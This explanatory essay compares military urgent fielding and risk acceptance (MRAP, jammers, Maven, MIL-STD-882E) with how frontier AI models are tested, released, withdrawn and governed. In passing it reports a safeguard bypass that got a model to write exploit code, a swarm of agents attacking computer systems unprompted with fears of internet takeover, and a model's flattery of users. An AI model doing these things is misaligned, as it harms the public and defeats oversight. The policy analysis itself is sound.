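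The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software flaws and written code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could do the same. Anthropic had an interest in that finding, but it named the models, so anyone with the Amazon report could check the claim. The company trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time but also interrupts harmless coding work more often. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension.

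If Anthropic's account is right, longer testing before release might not have prevented the suspension, because the company's testers could have found the same bypass and considered it minor. Anthropic, the government and other companies had no agreed scale for rating how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

Strong safeguards also limited independent testing. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, several organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test questions or passed them to a weaker model. Some organisations also withheld confidential questions because Anthropic would keep them for 30 days.

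### How do AI releases compare with the military cases?

The main similarities and differences are:

| | MRAP | Jammers | Project Maven | AI model on its developer's servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of urgency | Bombs killing troops | Bombs killing troops | Too much video, rival powers | Customers, rival companies and countries |
| Tested first | Blast protection | Blocking a trigger | Recognising objects | Dangerous capabilities, safeguards |
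| Overlap of use and testing | About 90% ordered before operational tests ended | New settings in the war zone | Six updates in just over a week | Red-teaming and monitoring after release |
| Time to correct a fault | Months or years | Weeks for settings, years for hardware | A day or two for an update | Hours to withdraw, days or weeks to repair |
| Who is exposed | Crews | Crews and nearby radio users | Analysts, later people near targets | Users and people who never used it |

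The biggest difference between fielding weapons early and releasing AI models early is the source of the urgency. Troops who risked a rollover in an MRAP would otherwise have faced bombs in a Humvee, so a commander could weigh one danger to them against the other. An AI company gains customers by releasing a model early, but a hospital that criminals attack with the model may never have been a customer. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) describes the industry as a race for market share and investors' money. AI can also meet a need as urgent as a commander's, as when Mythos Preview helped defenders repair software, but such a need justifies giving the model to defenders first rather than to everyone.

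The MRAP programme's managers put blast protection ahead of reliability in testing, and AI companies similarly pay particular attention to whether their models can help with weapons and cyberattacks. These priorities are sensible, but a fault in a less closely tested area can still reach a very large number of people, as GPT-4o's flattery did.

Concurrency also works differently for AI models because a company can offer a new one to every customer at once. The Marine Corps could not field 15,000 trucks in a day, so slow production gave it some time to notice faults. An AI company gets the same protection only if it chooses to start with a small release. OpenAI, for example, is opening Astra's more sensitive cybersecurity functions to approved users in phases.

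The strongest argument for releasing hosted AI models sooner than trucks is that a company can withdraw them. But Anthropic could not turn off Fable 5 in June without also cutting off its legitimate users. The more hospitals and businesses depend on a model, the more harm a sudden withdrawal does, so a company has to keep an older model ready to replace it.

### Weights that anyone can download

Some companies publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Anyone with enough computing power can then run the model or retrain it to remove its refusals. The developer can't withdraw the copies, or force anyone to install a corrected version or use its classifiers.

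A dangerous capability stays available for as long as someone keeps a copy of the model. Developers need to test helpful-only versions before they publish a model, because its refusals may not last.

Public weights make independent testing easier. METR has evaluated models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen without the companies' involvement. It needed no confidentiality agreement, and the developers could not swap in a weaker model during the test. But METR's report on DeepSeek-R1 came out on 5 March 2025, about six weeks after DeepSeek published the weights. If METR had found a serious danger, DeepSeek could not have recalled the model.

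A developer can get some of both benefits by running a model on its own servers for several months before publishing the weights. During that time, the developer can fix faults and let outsiders examine the model. This would delay researchers who need the weights, but they could still use the hosted version for much of their work.

### What would a mandatory wait cost?

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order under which AI companies can voluntarily let the US government examine their most advanced models for up to a month before public release, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* specifies up to 30 days before release to trusted partners, who may get a model before the public does. Because 30 days is the maximum, a company could take part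 and allow only a few days.

Trump had postponed an earlier, broader version of the order in May, reportedly after calls from technology executives and his former AI czar, David Sacks (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The order rules out mandatory licensing, but voluntary vetting did not remove the government's power to restrict a model after release. Ten days after signing the order, the administration used export controls against Fable 5.

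Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in June for mandatory testing for the most serious risks, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In November he proposed legislation that would include a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one (Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). Anthropic already observes a 14-day version of this wait, according to Parekh's *AI* (2026). The wait applies to using a model to build more AI, so it would not by itself keep a finished model from doctors or scientists.

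Amodei also makes the case against delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that his father died of a disease that doctors could cure a few years later, and that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, slowing AI down will lead to more deaths.

To use invented numbers, suppose AI will eventually prevent a million deaths a year, and a 75-day wait delays that whole benefit by 75 days. About 205,000 people would die because of the wait. It would still save more lives than it lost if it reduced the risk of a disaster that would kill 100 million people, provided the reduction was more than about 0.2 percentage points.

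Either side can change the answer by choosing different numbers, because nobody knows how many patients a future model would save. The example also probably overstates the harm of waiting. Doctors could keep using existing models, and new drugs would still need clinical trials, so delaying one model by 75 days would not necessarily delay a cure by 75 days.

Delaying a release is worthwhile only if developers use the time well. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He now believes an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. He points to an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems without being asked to, and fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet.

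Gaining that extra year would take about four of the proposed waits at 90 days each, or six at 60 days. If a company now produces a much stronger model every six months, and each wait adds its full length, the waits would take three to four years to add up to a year. Waiting alone would therefore gain time too slowly for the danger Amodei describes, although he also proposes outside testing, evaluators inside companies and broader limits on the pace of progress.

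Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry has shaped regulation to serve itself. The objection has some merit, because large companies can afford audits and resident evaluators more easily than start-ups can. But a wait that applies only to much stronger models would first delay the leading companies, including Anthropic. Whether it protected them from competitors would depend on where Congress set the threshold and whether companies catching up also had to wait.

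Karpf distrusts Amodei for a different reason. In September, before the November plan, he agreed that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but questioned whether the industry should regulate itself when Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A law would partly address his concern if someone other than the companies decided which models counted as much stronger and whether the tests were adequate.

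Foreign competition is harder to deal with. Amodei opposes a general pause partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. If American companies wait and Chinese ones do not, each wait could shorten the American lead by up to 90 days. He wants an agreement with China for this reason, but accepts that compliance would be hard to verify.

A fixed wait of sixty days is also far longer than SecureBio spent testing GPT-5.5, but it could be too short for experiments that nobody has designed yet. Congress could instead make the wait last until specified tests are complete, as it does for the full production of major weapons, and cap it so that slow testers could not delay a model indefinitely.

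## Who accepts the remaining risk, in the military and in AI companies?

However long a system is tested, someone eventually has to decide whether to use it when it could still hurt people. The remaining danger is called residual risk, and it includes the danger from faults that nobody has tested for. In the American military, a named official formally records the decision to go ahead despite this risk, a step called risk acceptance. AI companies make a similar decision each time they release a model, but nobody who approves the release represents the people the model could harm.

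### A rollover in the risk matrix

The Pentagon's method comes from *System Safety* (2012), a Department of Defense standard usually called MIL-STD-882E. The department last amended it in September 2023, according to AcqNotes, a reference site on defence buying. Engineers list the hazards they can identify and grade each one by severity and probability.

A hazard is Catastrophic if it could kill someone, cause permanent total disability or destroy $10 million of property. It is Critical if it could cause permanent partial disability or put at least three people in hospital. A Marginal hazard could cost someone a day's work, and a Negligible one would do less. Together, the two grades give a risk level:

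| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A risk's level determines who may accept it. Under Pentagon policy, a programme manager can accept Medium and Low risks. Serious risks go to the programme executive officer, who runs a group of related programmes, and High risks go to the service's acquisition executive, its top buying official. For Serious and High risks, a user representative equal in rank to the official accepting the risk must also formally agree. All this must happen before anyone is exposed to the hazard.

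MRAP rollovers count as Catastrophic because soldiers have drowned in them. Their probability is harder to grade, but accident records suggest about one rollover a month for every 1,000 trucks. At that rate, a truck that served for ten years would have an 11 percent chance of rolling over at least once. That probability fits the standard's description of a Remote hazard for a single item, "unlikely, but possible", so the risk is Serious.

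But a fleet of 10,000 trucks would have about ten rollovers a month. The standard describes probability separately for fleets, and ten a month fits "will occur frequently", which is Probable and makes the risk High. Even if only one rollover in ten killed someone, the fleet would have about one fatal rollover a month. The acquisition executive therefore has to sign only if the fleet description is used. That description is better here because the official accepts the risk for every crew.

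The standard also ranks the remedies. Engineers should first try to design the hazard out, then reduce it by changing the design, then add a device such as stability control, then add warnings. Training and protective gear come last, and programmes should avoid relying on them alone when a hazard could kill or permanently disable someone. MRAP officials nevertheless relied mainly on driver training to limit rollovers. Even if training had halved the number of rollovers, the fleet would still have had five a month and the risk would have remained High. The first MRAPs predate this edition of the standard, but an earlier edition had been in force since 2000.

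When the trucks first went to Iraq in large numbers, nobody had an accident rate for them. Under the standard, officials should preferably use figures, but they can use the verbal descriptions when they have none. An engineer in early 2007 might honestly have chosen "Remote". Once accidents show that a risk is higher than officials thought, someone has to accept it again at the new level, and that may have to be a more senior official.

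### What does the receiving commander sign?

The Army has a further check called materiel release, meant to confirm that equipment is safe, suitable and supportable before units receive it. An urgent materiel release is a shorter version for troops who are deployed or about to deploy. Under U.S. Army rules of January 2013, each urgent release covered a stated quantity, place and use. Programmes could not use one to make up for delays, meet a budget deadline or get around the ordinary process.

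Tharp and Voinier (2015) describe the steps in *An Analysis of Test and Evaluation in Rapid Acquisition Programs*. The programme office asks the Army Test and Evaluation Command (ATEC) to examine the equipment and pays for the work. ATEC first issues a safety release, which temporarily permits soldiers to handle the equipment in a particular test. According to ATEC's *Safety Verification*, the release may not require new testing if soldiers have used the system before or it is already sold commercially.

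After the tests, ATEC issues a safety confirmation, its finding on whether the equipment meets the safety requirements and which risks remain. It also writes a capabilities and limitations report for the receiving command. The report covers what the equipment can and cannot do, which tests those conclusions come from, what the tests left out and how troops should use the equipment.

The programme manager then sends the command a list of all known hazards, restrictions, and problems with support or with other equipment. A general or a civilian of equal rank signs a statement accepting the equipment, and the release authority can approve delivery. Tharp and Voinier count 32 activities or documents that a full release can involve. An urgent release needs six, two of them only for certain equipment, such as aircraft.

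Commanders could have learned from such a list which radios the early jammers blocked. But the 2013 rules allowed programmes up to a year after an urgent release to finish certifying that equipment worked with other systems, so a unit could spend most of its tour without the results.

To keep the acceptance current, the rules also required the safety office to review its assessment at least once a year, and whenever the equipment or its mission changed or an accident occurred. Moving a truck from Iraqi roads to Afghan valleys would count as a change of mission. If the known hazards or limitations had changed, the programme needed a new urgent release.

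GAO's *Army Acquisition Controls* (1991) recommended that the people who would use the equipment should vote on the boards that released it. The Army replied that they didn't need a vote, because a board could not release anything without the users' statement of acceptance. The signature gives users a veto, which is formally stronger than one vote among several, but the commander receives the statement at the end, when he can take or refuse the equipment but can no longer change the design. He is unlikely to refuse if bombs are killing his troops and he asked for the equipment himself.

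In July 2026 the Army gave its new portfolio acquisition executives the authority to release equipment. McCallum (2026), in *Army Signs Streamlined MRP Aligning Authority with PAEs to Accelerate Capability Delivery*, reports on a six-month pilot in which 26 programmes picked the requirements that suited their equipment from a library, instead of starting with a long checklist and arguing for deletions. One family of drones reached soldiers more than eight months sooner.

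McCallum, who leads the Army's work on materiel release, calls the pilot a clear success and argues that one executive can weigh risk, schedule and upkeep together. However, the article gives no figures for accidents or faults. The executive responsible for delivering equipment quickly now also decides whether it is safe enough to deliver. This makes an independent signature from the receiving command more important, but McCallum does not say what will happen to it.

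### Was the paperwork complete?

The most useful public audit covers special operations equipment, not the Army's urgent releases. Special Operations Command has its own release document, which certifies that equipment is effective, suitable and safe. If the equipment doesn't meet a key requirement, the command can issue a conditional release for limited use.

The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of U.S. Special Operations Command Testing and Evaluation* (2020) examined 10 of the 28 programmes that had received a release in fiscal years 2017 to 2019. For four of them, worth $494.1 million, officials had confirmed that the equipment met its key requirements or had listed the ones it did not meet. For the other six, worth $815.8 million, officials had not verified every key requirement, and the releases did not identify the gaps. For one programme, which supplied wearable computers and other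 network equipment, officials had not verified three of the four key requirements.

A spokesperson for the command told Task & Purpose that the equipment worked well and that staff had merely been inconsistent in documenting the tests. That may be true of most of it, although users had reported a task they could not do with the network equipment (the published audit omits which one). Even if all the equipment worked, a soldier reading the release could not tell which requirements it had met and which nobody had checked. The command agreed to name unmet requirements in future releases, restrict how troops use the equipment and state what must happen before the restrictions end.

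The auditors chose mostly expensive programmes, so six out of ten is not an estimate for the whole command. The DoD Inspector General's earlier report, *USSOCOM Needs to Consistently Follow Guidance to Revalidate Capability Requirements*, made a similar finding about a small drone that had missed key requirements in operational testing before the command fielded it.

American units in Afghanistan encountered toxic industrial chemicals that their ordinary detectors could not identify. Tharp and Voinier recount that an urgent request produced 16 chemical detection kits, and a joint urgent request raised the number to 40. When the services decided to make the kit permanent, they planned to go straight to early production, since it was made of existing products. They had to go back a stage because no independent data supported many of the manufacturers' claims. If the earlier kits used the same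 products, soldiers had been relying on those claims in the field.

### Who signed for the MRAP and Maven?

With senior officials' approval, the MRAP programme manager took the financial risk of ordering trucks before testing them. The public record is less clear about who accepted the danger to crews. Since the designers knew that the trucks could roll over, someone must have decided that protection from bombs was worth that danger. But no public document appears to name the official who decided this, give the assumed probability of a rollover or show that a representative of the users agreed.

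Less is on record about Maven. In the 2017 memo that created the project, Robert Work set tasks and deadlines but no acceptable rate of missed people or false alarms. In his 2026 order, Feinberg promised clear lines of accountability, which suggests they had been unclear for years.

The military rarely publishes its hazard records, so signed risk acceptances may exist for both. Outsiders and the families of people who died can't check whether they do.

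### The waiver for autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense requires more senior approval for some autonomous weapons than for trucks. Its *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, aims to reduce the chance that a weapon with autonomous functions will attack an unintended target. According to the Congressional Research Service, three officials must approve certain weapons before formal development begins: the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the under secretaries for policy and for research. These weapons need a second approval before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition taking the place of the under secretary for research.

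The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review in cases of "urgent military need". Human Rights Watch (2023) calls the waiver a loophole, and notes that the 2012 version of the directive already had one. A single official in the department that wants the weapon can decide both that the need is urgent and that the review can be skipped. The waiver removes the requirement to persuade three reviewers with different jobs, but the Deputy Secretary outranks all three, so someone senior still has to take responsibility.

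It is unclear how often the Pentagon has used the review or the waiver. A spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through the review. Breaking Defense (2023) pointed out that this could mean either that no weapon had met the criteria or that those that did had received waivers. A provision drafted for the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 would require the Secretary to tell Congress about each waiver, why it was issued and how long it should last.

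The definitions of autonomous weapons matter as much as the waiver, because a weapon that falls outside them needs neither senior review nor a waiver. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for updating the existing definitions instead of replacing them. The Pentagon was due to update its 2023 directive by early September 2026.

### Who decides at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind?

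The three companies have each published a framework that links dangerous capabilities to the safeguards a model needs before release. They revise these documents often. In the versions they published in 2025, the decisions worked as follows:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews the evidence | A safety advisory group of staff | Internal teams, with some outside advice | Internal safety councils |
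| Who decides | The chief executive or a delegate | The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer | A corporate governance body |
| Who stands above them | The board, which can reverse the decision | The board, with a trust that is kept informed | Google's management |
| What the public sees | Framework, system cards | Framework, system cards, some risk reports | Framework, model cards, some safety reports |

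OpenAI's framework comes closest to the military's language because it expressly makes the chief executive or a delegate responsible for accepting residual risk. The safety advisory group can only make recommendations, but the safety and security committee, made up of directors, can block a release. When OpenAI changed its corporate structure in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that this committee could halt a release even if the model met the company's own thresholds.

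Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust learn of major safety decisions. The trust's members own no shares but can appoint a majority of the directors. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and began publishing regular reports on the overall risk from its models. Google DeepMind's framework assigns the decision to accept the remaining risk to a corporate body, so a reader can't tell which person would be accountable for it.

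Staff and outside testers can object, but the companies can overrule them, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update. In military terms, the chief executive sets the risk matrix, heads the organisation that built the system and then accepts the risk. The nearest equivalents to a users' representative are OpenAI's committee and Anthropic's trust. Both are a real check because their members can resist commercial pressure without losing a bonus or promotion. But the public did not choose and cannot remove those members, and a hospital whose records could be stolen with a model's help has no seat on either body. The attorneys general are public officials, but they do not approve individual models.

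### What does the law require of developers?

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its strictest requirements apply to companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

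When a company releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessment and describe any part outsiders played in it. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law protects employees who report serious dangers, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A company that follows its own framework can still release a dangerous model, because the law does not set a maximum level of risk.

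The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred companies from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating amendments that brought it much closer to California's less strict law. The amended act requires companies to report incidents within 72 hours, but it does not take effect until 1 January 2027.

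The European Union's AI Act imposes the broadest duties of the three. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can require it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

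A company can show that it complies by following the EU's code of practice. The code's signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, decide in advance how much risk they will accept, with a safety margin for what their tests could have missed. They are to go ahead with a model only if its risks stay within that level, and they send their reasoning to the EU's AI Office. This is the closest civilian equivalent of the military matrix, but each company draws up its own. None of the three laws requires a public official to approve a model before release.

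### Who gets hurt, and whom can they sue?

Soldiers do not choose their equipment, but their commanders can refuse it, at least on paper. Commanders usually want their troops to survive, both for the troops' sake and because the mission depends on them, though they may still accept a danger that an individual soldier would refuse. No one in the chain of command represents civilians near the fighting. American jammers, for example, blocked the radios of Iraqi ambulance crews, who had not agreed to that risk.

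Soldiers and their families can rarely go to court. In *Feres v. United States* (1950), the Supreme Court ruled that service members cannot sue the federal government for injuries that arise from their service. Congress has since allowed claims for medical malpractice in military hospitals, but not for injuries caused by faulty trucks. Foreign civilians face other barriers, because the law that lets people sue the government excludes claims for injuries that happen abroad or arise from wartime combat.

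Suing the manufacturer is difficult too. In 1983 a Marine helicopter crashed off Virginia and its co-pilot drowned. His father sued the manufacturer because the escape hatch opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a military contractor is not liable for a design defect if

- the government approved reasonably precise specifications
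- the equipment met them
- the contractor warned the government of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

The family of a soldier who drowned in an MRAP would face both obstacles. The argument for these obstacles is that judges and juries are badly placed to second-guess how the military trades one danger against another, and that contractors would add the cost of lawsuits to their prices. But the third condition covers only dangers the contractor knows about. A company has to disclose any fault its testing finds, but can keep its protection without disclosing anything if it never looks. When soldiers can't sue, their safety depends more on the military's internal tests and sign-offs.

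AI companies have no comparable immunity when they sell to the public, but courts have decided little about their liability. A person harmed by a chatbot can claim that the company was negligent or that the chatbot was a defective product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let both kinds of claim proceed against the chatbot company Character Technologies over the suicide of a 14-year-old. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court ruled on whether such software counts as a product.

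In another case, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI in August 2025, accusing it of squeezing months of planned safety tests of GPT-4o into a week. OpenAI denies responsibility for the death. If a court accepted that shortening tests can be negligent, companies would have a strong reason to keep good records of who approved a release and why.

Since January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot escape liability in California by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. A stricter European directive will cover products sold after 9 December 2026. Under it, software counts as a product, and an injured person does not have to prove that the developer was careless. The developer can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, unless a country removes that defence.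 This test is tougher than the one in *Boyle* because a company can be liable for a defect it did not know about but could have found.

Lawsuits work best for harms that are common and easy to trace. If a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital, patients who sue the developer have to show that the model made a difference to the attack and that the developer should be liable for someone else's crime. Liability also deters less as the possible harm grows. A company worth $50 billion cannot pay for $500 billion of damage, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no reason to worry about the last $450 billion.

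### Can anyone accept a risk that has not been measured?

Military commanders routinely accept the remaining risk of fielding weapons before full testing. The best argument in their favour is that refusing a weapon also carries risk. A general who turned down an untested MRAP in 2007 would have left crews in Humvees, which were more vulnerable to roadside bombs. Someone has to make the judgement either way, and signing for the risk makes that person responsible for it.

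A short trial can also put a rough upper limit on the risk. If a few trucks drove 60,000 miles without a rollover, an official could formally accept a risk of up to one rollover per 20,000 miles on similar roads without knowing the real rate.

The opposing argument is that accepting a risk means comparing it with a benefit, which nobody can do without knowing the size of the risk. The Department of Defense standard requires officials to accept "known" hazards, so a signature does not cover a fault that no one has looked for. Grading by verbal description also encourages wishful thinking, since a hazard rated Remote is easier to get approved than one rated Probable. And people can't agree to a danger that nobody has described to them. Commanders who received special operations equipment with unverified requirements could not weigh that risk, because the releases did not list those requirements.

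The standard's rules for software treat the probability of failure as too hard to estimate from past records, so they require more analysis and testing the worse the possible accident and the more control the software has. If the programme leaves out work required for the most critical software, the omission counts as a High risk. The programme manager must then either fund the work or ask the acquisition executive to accept the risk. By this logic, Maven should have been reassessed when it went from counting cars to helping plan strikes.

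AI companies could treat missing tests in the same way. When Apollo reported that three days was too short to draw strong conclusions about GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI could have recorded Astra's alignment as a high risk until someone finished the tests. The board would then have had to accept that risk openly or wait. This rule would only stop a company from treating an unfinished test as a pass. Some tests have not been invented yet, so a model could stay at high risk forever, but the company could still release it if the board openly accepted the risk.

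The size of the possible loss matters more than whether the risk has been measured. An urgent release of 50 trucks with crews of five exposes 250 crew members at a time, and their commander can take the trucks out of use the next day. A general can reasonably accept an unmeasured risk under these conditions if the known gaps are listed. A chief executive who releases a model to hundreds of millions of people cannot limit the harm in a similar way, and most of the people who could be harmed have not agreed to the risk. The decision is more like the general's if the company starts with a small group of users, and less like it if the company publishes the model's weights, because no one can later reverse that release.
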